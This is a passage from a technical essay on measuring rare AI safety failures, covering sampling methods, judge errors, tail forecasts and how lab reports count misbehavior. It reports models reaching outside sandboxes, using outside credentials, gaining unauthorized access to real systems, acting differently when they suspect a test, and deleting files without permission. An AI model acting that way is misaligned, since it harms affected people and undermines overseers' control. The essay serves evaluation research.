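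On about 95 of JailbreakBench's 100 prompts, GPT-4o mini almost always refuses, and it takes many refusals to establish that a prompt's refusal probability θ is above 0.95. All of those prompts stay unsettled, so the method keeps sampling them, much as cycling through the prompts would. Ten refusals in ten replies give a 97% posterior probability that θ is above 0.8, but only 69% that it is above 0.95. With a threshold of 0.8, the method can therefore soon stop sampling those prompts and concentrate on the few with uncertain refusal rates.

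Polarization helps adaptive sampling when the threshold lies in the empty middle of the distribution and hinders it when the threshold is close to a large peak.

The savings also depend on how error is measured. Kher and colleagues measured it against the estimate their own model would give after seeing every stored reply. By that measure, with a budget of ten samples per prompt, cycling had about three times the error of the greedy version on the household tasks and the web-search questions. When they measured error against a direct count of prompts whose observed success rate exceeded the threshold, cycling's error was only 2% higher on the household tasks and 11% higher on the web-search questions. The direct count is noisy because these benchmarks had only 20 stored replies per prompt, so the greedy version's true advantage is hard to determine.

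After adaptive sampling, an average should give each prompt equal weight, because pooling all the replies would give too much weight to the prompts sampled most. Singh and Singh also point out that the usual analysis of counts assumes the same number of samples for every prompt, and that extra samples on difficult prompts don't remove the need for assumptions about larger numbers of tries.

Separate adaptive runs would test two models on different mixtures of prompts, which complicates comparing them. Kher and colleagues suggest choosing prompts by the combined expected reduction and sampling both models each time. In a simulation with a budget of half a sample per prompt, this identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for cycling.

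### How judge errors change the shape

Every method so far takes the labels as correct. Suppose the judge labels a real failure as a failure with probability s, and wrongly labels a harmless reply as a failure with probability f. If these errors are independent from reply to reply, the measured probability is

θ_measured = f + (s − f) × θ.

A prompt that never fails now has a measured θ of f, and one that always fails has a measured θ of s. The errors compress the distribution into the range from f to s and multiply its variance by (s−f)².

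If f is 1% and s is 95%, set C would appear to have two groups of prompts, at 1% and 95%. Its between-prompt share would fall from 1 to about 0.85. After five samples per prompt, about 7% of prompts would have mixed results, even though the model always behaves the same way on any given prompt.

False alarms can also look like rare failures. If a judge has a false-alarm rate f of 1%, a prompt that never fails produces the same counts as a prompt that fails 1% of the time with a perfect judge. These errors add up as the number of samples grows, which also undermines Ye's lower bound, because that bound assumes every recorded success is real.

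Consistent errors leave the distribution looking as polarized as before but put prompts in the wrong group. If a judge misreads every reply to one prompt in the same way, that prompt's measured θ moves from one end of the distribution to the other.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in *The Instability of Safety*, made random errors, sometimes labeling identical replies differently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same reply five times to 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them (5.8%). The judge alone therefore caused the label changes for at least nine of the 81 Qwen prompts whose labels changed at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels for only one of 643 such prompts, so an error rate measured on one model's replies may not apply to another's.

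Disagreements between judges were larger. Among about 35,000 replies from these two models, Claude labeled 2,915 as fully compliant and Llama 3.1 70B labeled 1,955. Llama labeled as refusals nearly a third of the replies that Claude labeled fully compliant. Nobody checked these replies by hand, so it isn't clear which judge was right, but the choice of judge has a large effect on any estimate of rare compliance.

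Automatic scoring has similar problems. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 7.3% of runs exceeded a time limit, and the same code can pass or fail depending on the server's speed. Some of the apparent variation within problems may therefore come from the scoring.

When f and s are known, solving the equation above corrects the measured rate:

θ = (θ_measured − f) / (s − f).

If the measured failure rate is 3%, the false positive rate f is 1%, and the sensitivity s is 95%, the corrected failure rate is 2.1%. But if f is really 3%, the corrected rate is zero. When failures are rare, a small error in f can account for the entire result.

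Running the judge at temperature 0 makes its labels more repeatable, but they can still be wrong. If failures are rare, a person can usually check every reply the judge flags, which removes most false alarms. Finding the failures the judge missed also requires checking a random sample of the replies it passed.

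## Estimating rare failures and untested prompts

A safety test can miss failures because a tested prompt fails too rarely for any failure to appear in its samples, or because untested prompts fail far more often than any prompt in the test. More efficient sampling helps find rare failures on a known prompt. Estimating failure rates on untested prompts requires a forecast, whose accuracy depends on its assumptions about how those prompts resemble the tested ones.

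### Rare failures on a known prompt

If a prompt has a failure probability θ of one in 10,000, users who submit it a million times will see about 100 failures, but a tester who draws 500 samples has a 95% chance of seeing none. With n samples, the standard error as a fraction of θ is about 1/√(nθ), so reducing it to 10% for this prompt would take a million samples. Plain sampling is computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

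Low probabilities like these seem to be common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests that were not worded to get past a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests at temperature 0, and at least one harmful reply in 10,000 to 74.0% of them at temperature 1. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from judge errors, which add up over so many replies.

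### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws them from an altered version of the model that fails more often. The tester then weights each failure by how likely the original model was to give that exact reply. If p(x) is the original model's probability of reply x and q(x) is the altered model's, the estimate from n samples is

θ ≈ (1/n) × Σ b(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

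where b is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The altered model gives reply x with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the weight, so the average over many samples is the sum of p(x) over all failing replies. That sum is θ.

For example, suppose the original model can fail in only two ways, reply X and reply Y.

| Reply | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected count in 500 samples |
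|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (failure) | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 100 |
| Y (failure) | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| All others | 0.9999 | 0.6 | Not needed | 300 |

With the expected counts, the weights add up to 100 × 0.0004 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct θ. The standard error is about 7% of θ. Plain sampling would need about two million samples to reach the same precision.

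Real savings are much smaller because a reply's weight is a product over hundreds of tokens, so weights can differ by many orders of magnitude. The worst case is an altered model that rarely fails in the original's usual way. Suppose it gave reply X only once in 1,000 samples, which would raise X's weight to 0.08. There is a 61% chance that X would not appear in 500 samples, and the estimate would then be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. If X appeared once, the estimate would jump to about 0.00018. The estimates would still be right on average, but most would be too low, and the samples would not show that anything was missing.

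### How many samples the method saves

Angell and colleagues weakened the tendency to refuse in copies of five open models, and tuned how much they weakened it so that the estimates would vary as little as possible. For most requests, 1,000 samples from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that they could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

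At that level, the check is loose. If θ is one in 10,000, then 10,000 plain samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time, and the comparison left out requests whose samples contained no failures. It can therefore confirm the rough size of such a θ but not its exact value, and it can't test the smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. An altered model that didn't fail in the original's usual way could also produce a figure that low.

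Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, got less favorable results from the method of Angell and colleagues. They had a very small model write stories and measured how often one opening led to a toxic story. The true probability was about 1.2 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the method's estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, compared with the 2.9 in 100,000 that plain sampling would have had. The saving in samples evidently depends on the model, the behavior and how well the altered version of the model suits them.

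Their own method samples only from the original model. It pauses generation at intervals and continues more copies of the unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished replies look risky. The method might continue a total of 500 copies of those ten and 500 of the other 990. The risky copies together still represent 1% of the probability, so each has a weight of 0.002%, and each of the others has a weight of 0.198%. The total weight of the replies that end in failure is an estimate of θ that is right on average, even if the method is bad at identifying risky replies.

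Bad guesses only make the estimate noisier. In the story test, the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about twice as many samples to match that. On requests to Llama 3.1 8B about disinformation, harassment and illegal goods, the method's average estimates were closer to the truth than those of Angell's method. But its estimates for the disinformation and harassment requests, which had failure rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, varied between runs at least as much as plain sampling's would have. The method seems to help only when failures are rarer than that.

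Sampling from the original model also helps if testers later widen their definition of a failure, because an altered model tuned to the old definition may rarely produce the newly included failures. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the old samples, Angell's method gave an estimate 58% too low, while their own method was off by between 1% and 14%.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blended the original model with a less safe version in different proportions and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rose. Suppose blends with 60%, 70% and 80% of the original comply 30%, 6% and 1.2% of the time. Each step divides the rate by five, so after two more steps, the original model should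 comply about 0.05% of the time.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on requests that Qwen3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to separate the requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it wouldn't. The blends matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and they did better than importance sampling. However, this test measures only how well a method ranks requests, so estimates that were all ten times too low would have scored just as well. The importance sampling in this comparison also used the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues did. Pernice and Aranguri caution that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

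All of these methods need access to the model's token probabilities or internal activations, so for most commercial models only the developer can use them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers another way to explore rare replies, using a long chain of small random changes.

### From tested prompts to untested ones

A precise estimate of θ for one prompt may be of little use in predicting θ for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Many paraphrases changed the estimated θ by several orders of magnitude. Fresh samples confirmed that the differences were real. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100 tries to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimates.

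The simplest forecast for new prompts uses F, the fraction of tested prompts whose θ is at most t. It estimates the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a θ above t as 1 − Fⁿ. For instance, if one tested prompt in 1,000 has a θ above t, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will. Angell and colleagues found that this forecast worked well when they used 30% of their paraphrases to predict the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests had paraphrases in both groups, which made the prediction easier.

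This formula can't predict anything worse than the worst tested prompt. If no tested prompt exceeds t, F is 1 and the forecast is zero, even for a billion new prompts.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues developed a forecast that can go beyond the tested range. They first find θ for each of m test prompts and convert it to a score,

s = −log(−log θ),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with θ and can be any number, so every extrapolated score converts back to a valid probability. A θ of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 1% has a score of −1.53 and 50% has a score of 0.37.

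They then rank the scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, which is the share of all prompts that would score higher. The highest of m scores gets about 1/(m+1), the second highest 2/(m+1), and so on. Ordinary least squares fits a line to the ten highest scores,

log S = a × s + b,

where the slope a is negative. To forecast the highest θ among n new prompts, they set S to 1/n, solve for s and convert it back to a probability.

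Suppose the fitted line gives a θ of 0.1% for the worst prompt in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −log θ falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5 for a tenfold increase in prompts. Extending the line gives a θ of 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose survival probability is

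S = 1 − exp(−e^(−(s−μ)/β))

for some constants μ and β. When s is large, the inner exponential is tiny and S is almost equal to it, so log S is close to −(s−μ)/β, which is a straight line in s. The theory allows two other limiting shapes as well, and doesn't guarantee that ten scores from a test of 1,000 prompts are far enough into the tail for the line to hold. Jones and colleagues give an intuitive argument for expecting a Gumbel distribution, but their main support is that the forecasts often worked.

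### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous technical topics. Jones and colleagues used a test set of 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest θ among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base models, which had not had safety training. To avoid sampling, they defined θ as the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate directly from the token probabilities.

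The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The baseline probably did worse because ordinary prompts largely determine the shape of the fitted distribution, including its tail.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, most were useful, but the rest must have been off by about 3.4 or more on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with test sets of 100 prompts to 1.3 with test sets of 1,000.

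The probability of one exact answer leaves out other ways to give the same information. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore sampled at least 100 replies per prompt and counted those containing a key term. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that new prompts would be no worse than the worst tested one. But these probabilities were much higher than those of exact answers, which left less room for large errors, and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts.

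Another experiment varied the system prompt and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half the baseline's. The same line can also be used to forecast the share of prompts above a threshold. On the dangerous topics, the average error of these forecasts was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline.

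### Ten points and a curved tail

With only ten points, chance can move the line considerably. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, calculated how large the error would be if the tail were perfectly straight. With 44 test prompts and 891 in use, a ratio of about 20, the typical error was like misjudging the number of prompts in use by a factor of about 25. In the example above, the line gives a θ of 6.6% for the worst of 20,000 prompts, but an error of that size could mean that the actual value was 0.8% or 21%.

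When the tail is straight, the forecast is also too high on average. If the model will be used on 100 times as many prompts as were tested, the average forecast matches the worst score expected from 4.6 times the intended number of prompts. This is partly because the usual estimates of survival probability are too close together for the highest scores, which exaggerates how fast scores rise as prompts get rarer. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases instead of half. Fitting more than ten points usually reduces the noise, but the extra points come from less extreme prompts, where the line may be a worse approximation.

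A real tail may also curve. If high scores become rare faster than the line implies, as in a normal distribution, the forecast will be too high. If they become rare more slowly, the forecast will be too low, which is the more dangerous error.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would open with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated this probability for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Noise is unlikely to cause underestimates for all 11, so a curved tail or a distinct group of high-risk prompts probably contributed.

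### A small group that the test misses

Suppose a fraction ε of prompts belongs to a separate group that nearly always fails. The chance that a test of m prompts includes none of them while n prompts in use include at least one is

(1−ε)^m × [1 − (1−ε)^n].

If ε is one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss the group about 90% of the time, but 100,000 prompts in use will almost certainly include prompts from it, about ten on average. In the earlier example, the forecast for the worst of those 100,000 prompts would still be 13%, but the actual value would be close to 100%.

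The forecast therefore fails when there is a small unseen group. A different curve wouldn't help, because the test results would look the same with or without the group. The zero-inflated models had a similar problem, since five replies were too few to distinguish a θ of zero from a tiny one.

A larger test helps only if it includes prompts from the group. Even a test of 10,000 prompts would miss the group 37% of the time, and cutting that to 5% takes about 30,000. Including one or two members still isn't enough for a good forecast. They would be the highest of the ten points and could tilt the line sharply, so the result would depend on how many happened to be in the test. The line would describe the group itself only if the test contained many more than ten members, which would take well over 100,000 prompts.

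Polarized data make such groups plausible. Larsen's refusal data, for example, include a small peak of prompts that the model fully complied with every time. If all the other prompts have a θ of exactly zero, the forecast can't be computed, because the score of zero is minus infinity. Jones and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when fewer than ten prompts on a topic had produced any harmful reply after 100 tries, so they raised the number of replies to 500.

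Jones and colleagues' experiments were unlikely to contain a hidden group, because the same model wrote both the test prompts and the later prompts for each topic, using the same set of instructions. Real users are more varied, and some change their prompts in response to refusals. Jones and colleagues note that they did not study such shifts between testing and use.

Schwarzer and Niekum used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous request. They told a small model to keep a password secret and measured the probability that each prompt would make it reveal the password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially effective kind, so a test of 44 prompts usually included none of these, while a set of 891 usually included at least one. The forecasts were too low, as the researchers intended. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family and the later prompts came from the others, the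 squared error was 4.5 times as large.

The same could easily happen with refusals. If Kanke had written only the eight templates that GPT-5.5 usually refused, the test would have had no data on the prompts that the model nearly always answers.

A tester can allow for some shifts. If high-scoring prompts are at most ten times as common in use as in the test source, the tester can forecast for ten times as many prompts. In the example, that raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 13% to 26%. But the tester has to know the limit of ten, and no such limit exists for a kind of prompt that the test source never produces. Overall similarity between the two sources isn't enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their one-in-n scores when n is large.

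They propose changing the model instead, by training it until its highest scores fall on the line. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The training included examples of the rare prompts, so it doesn't protect against a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of. It could also make the scores less informative, if the model learned to lower them without becoming safer.

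Testers can also search for failing prompts by adjusting the wording until the model fails. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may miss a group of failing prompts by varying the wrong features, or may find failures too rare to matter. Even when a search finds a failing prompt, testers still need a sample of real user prompts to estimate how often users will send ones like it.

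## Reporting the distribution alongside the rate

In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published misbehavior figures for several Claude models. Some are shares of all replies, some are shares of test scenarios, and one is a count from repeated runs of a single task. Only the last gives a direct estimate of θ.

### What recent reports count

| Model | Behavior | Figure | Share of what |
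|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Some unwanted actions while completing a user's task | Under 0.01% | Monitored completions |
| Mythos 5.2 | Acting on a belief that it is being tested | 43% | Audit transcripts |
| Mythos 5.2 | Using credentials or files from outside a sandbox | 3.1% | Scenarios |
| Mythos 5 | Going beyond the scope of a hacking test | 9 of 43 | Runs of one challenge |

The first figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. It is a rate over completions, meaning individual sampled replies, so it doesn't show whether the behavior is spread across tasks or concentrated in a few.

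The 43% comes from an automated audit in which a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the card reports the share that score 6 or more. This threshold applies to a single transcript's score, not to a prompt's probability, so the figure would be the same if 43% of scenarios always passed it or if every scenario passed it 43% of the time. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common this awareness is.

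An earlier audit had enough data to separate those two cases. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, or about two per scenario. Anthropic could estimate the between-prompt share from these sessions by counting how often both sessions in a scenario showed a behavior. If the wording differed between the two sessions, the estimate would measure variation between scenarios rather than between exact prompts.

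AISI's result is the easiest to interpret. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. If every run used the same prompt, θ is probably between 10% and 36%. It also matters that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

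The choice of denominator can greatly change a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. A first scan found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts where the model might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four, or one in 120 million, but in most of the added transcripts the model probably had no opportunity for this behavior. It is more useful to know that all four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet, than to know either rate.

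Some published results are at least broken down by topic. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's safety filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and about 40% for biology, so a biologist should expect a smaller reduction than 55%. If those two topics cover all the blocks, cybersecurity accounted for about three quarters of them with Fable 5.1.

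### Three percent of samples or three percent of scenarios

The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is a share of scenarios, as are the 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and the 39% for Mythos 5. The test was probably Siren, which *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes as a set of routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In each task, something outside the sandbox would help the agent finish.

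If testers run each scenario once, the share of scenarios that show a behavior equals the share of samples that show it. With repeated runs, the two shares can differ widely. Suppose a test runs 200 scenarios ten times each, and 3% of the 2,000 samples show the behavior. Those 60 samples could come from six scenarios (3%) that show it in every run, or from 60 scenarios (30%) that show it once each.

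Suppose a tester runs each of 200 scenarios ten times, and 3% of the scenarios show the behavior at least once. Those six scenarios could contain from six to 60 failing samples, so the rate over samples is between 0.3% and 3%. In general, with n runs per scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one failure is between one and n times the rate over samples. This share tends to rise with n, so doubling the number of runs tends to make the same model look worse. A tester might instead count a scenario only when most of its runs fail, which gives a third figure.

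The large gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 remains under most of these readings. Even if a single failure made a scenario count as failed, Mythos 5 must also have had the higher failure rate per sample, provided every scenario had the same number of runs, up to 12. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to mean much, since it would amount to two scenarios in a test of 1,000.

The definition of the behavior matters at least as much. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. If the 3.1% comes from the same test, counting every reach outside the sandbox would make it roughly six to 11 times as high. Simple mitigations, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%, so a rate from this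 test means little without the instructions the model received.

### Humanity's First Exam

A capability benchmark from November 2026 shows how much a second summary can add. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

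The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed 85.8% of families on average. The gap was much wider for weaker models. The lowest-scoring model solved nearly 99% of families when one success in repeated tries was enough, but 18.6% when it had to be right every time.

The drop from 97% to 86% is much smaller than evenly spread errors would have produced. If each answer independently had a 96% to 98% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only 52% to 72% of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and passed 92.4% of families, but would have passed only 70% if its errors were evenly spread. Its mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of families. If they were all in the 7.6% of families it didn't pass, it would be wrong on about 29% of its answers there.

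The family score can't show whether failures come from differences between repeats of the same question or between variants of it. Suppose a model gets 75% of its answers right in a family of four variants. It might always miss one variant, or it might miss each variant a quarter of the time. Either way, it would pass the family about 1% of the time or less. The researchers sampled every question six times, so the number of correct answers per variant would usually distinguish the two patterns. The first gives 0, 6, 6 and 6 correct answers, while the second typically gives four or five for each variant.

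These scores also don't measure reliability on everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had missed it at least once in four tries. People missed some of the questions too, with human raters averaging 90.8% on a single attempt. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that the researchers calculated the error bars by redrawing whole families of questions at random 10,000 times, which allows for variants of one question failing together.

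### An example report

The most useful thing a tester can publish is a table with one row per prompt, giving the number of samples, the number that showed the behavior, and a label for the request. Readers can calculate almost any summary from it. The table also needs a note listing the model version, system prompt, temperature, other sampling settings and judge, ideally with the judge's error rate on replies a person has checked.

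Some benchmarks already come close to reporting a probability for each question. SimpleBench runs each model five times on over 200 trick questions, at a stated temperature of 0.7, but its leaderboard gives only the average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* has a grid of 19 models by 1,792 expert-level questions, with 39% of the cells filled. Each filled cell is marked right or wrong, so it can't show a probability the way an entry such as "4 of 5" could.

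Per-prompt counts are also fairly reproducible. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) split Qwen3 8B's 50 replies to each question into two halves. On each of six benchmarks, the questions' success rates in the two halves had a rank correlation of at least 0.85. The ordering of questions is therefore mostly not noise, though any single rate may still be imprecise.

To see what such a table adds, imagine a company choosing between two assistants, P and Q, that organize employees' files. The company wants to know how often each one deletes a file without permission. Testers write 40 requests with five phrasings each and run all 200 prompts 20 times at temperature 1.0. The judge is a script that compares the files before and after each run. The report might look like this:

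| Summary | Assistant P | Assistant Q |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate rate | 3% (120 of 4,000) | 3% (120 of 4,000) |
| Prompts with 0 failures in 20 | 109 | 193 |
| Prompts with 1 to 3 failures | 91 | 0 |
| Prompts with 10 failures | 0 | 2 |
| Prompts with 20 failures | 0 | 5 |
| Prompts failing in over half of runs | 0% | 2.5% |
| 95th percentile of prompt failure rates | 10% | 0% |
| 99th percentile of prompt failure rates | 15% | 100% |
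| Worst prompt | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Requests with any failure | 38 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Between-prompt share | About 0 | 0.91 |

The five prompts that Q always fails are the five phrasings of a request to free up disk space. The other two are phrasings of a request to remove duplicate files.

The aggregate rates are tied, so if the company saw only those, it might buy the cheaper assistant. With the full report, it can choose Q and have a person handle the two requests that Q failed on. Q had no failures in 3,800 runs of the other 38 requests, so its average failure rate on them is probably below 0.1%. The company should confirm this with fresh runs, because it picked which requests to exclude after seeing the results. Excluding a few requests wouldn't fix P, which failed at least once on nearly every request. P would need a general safeguard, such as asking for confirmation before each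 deletion.

P would instead be the better choice if the company wanted an assistant mainly to free up disk space every night, because Q would delete something it shouldn't every night, while P would do so about one night in 33.

The counts should come first because a tester who published only one percentile could favor either assistant by choosing which one. The median failure rate is zero for both assistants, but Q looks better at the 95th percentile and P looks better at the 99th.

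### Leaks, worst cases and cost

Publishing the prompts is risky because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, as may have happened with the insider-trading scenario. Aithos recommends keeping published safety prompts out of training wherever possible and adding families of paraphrases that testers never publish. Publishing a list of the harmful requests a model answers most often would also help people who want those answers.

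Testers can avoid both problems by publishing the counts without the text. Each row would have a code for the prompt, a code for the request and a broad topic. If the codes stay the same across models, readers can also see whether a new model fails on the same prompts as the old one.

If researchers keep their prompts private, readers can't check whether the prompts were sensible or the labels correct. *Humanity's First Exam* offers a compromise, with 112 questions public and 432 private. The public questions are a sample stratified by category. If later models improve much more on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage is a likely reason. For dangerous requests, where even a sample may be too sensitive to publish, an outside body such as AISI could inspect the prompts and labels privately.

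Worst-prompt figures grow with the size of the test and are also affected by sampling noise. P's counts are about what we would expect if every prompt had a θ of exactly 3%, but its worst prompts failed in 15% of runs. In a test of 2,000 such prompts, at least one would almost certainly fail in 20% of runs or more. Testers should therefore run the worst prompts again and report the new counts separately. On the rerun, the failure rate of P's worst prompts would drop to about 3%, while that of Q's would stay near 100%. A high percentile is also better than the maximum for comparing tests of different sizes, since it doesn't automatically rise as testers add prompts.

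Cost is a fair objection to running every prompt 20 times, but it doesn't apply to publishing counts that testers already have. A tester who has run each prompt only once can learn a lot by rerunning just the prompts that failed. If a fraction R of them fail again, then

between-prompt share = (R − μ) / (1 − μ),

because R estimates E[θ²]/μ. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts fail, and 27 of those fail again on a second run. The share is then (0.9 − 0.03)/0.97, or about 0.90, with a standard error of roughly 0.06. The reruns add only 3% to the number of runs. They can't find prompts that fail occasionally and happened to pass the first time, so a tester who needs those must still repeat the whole set.
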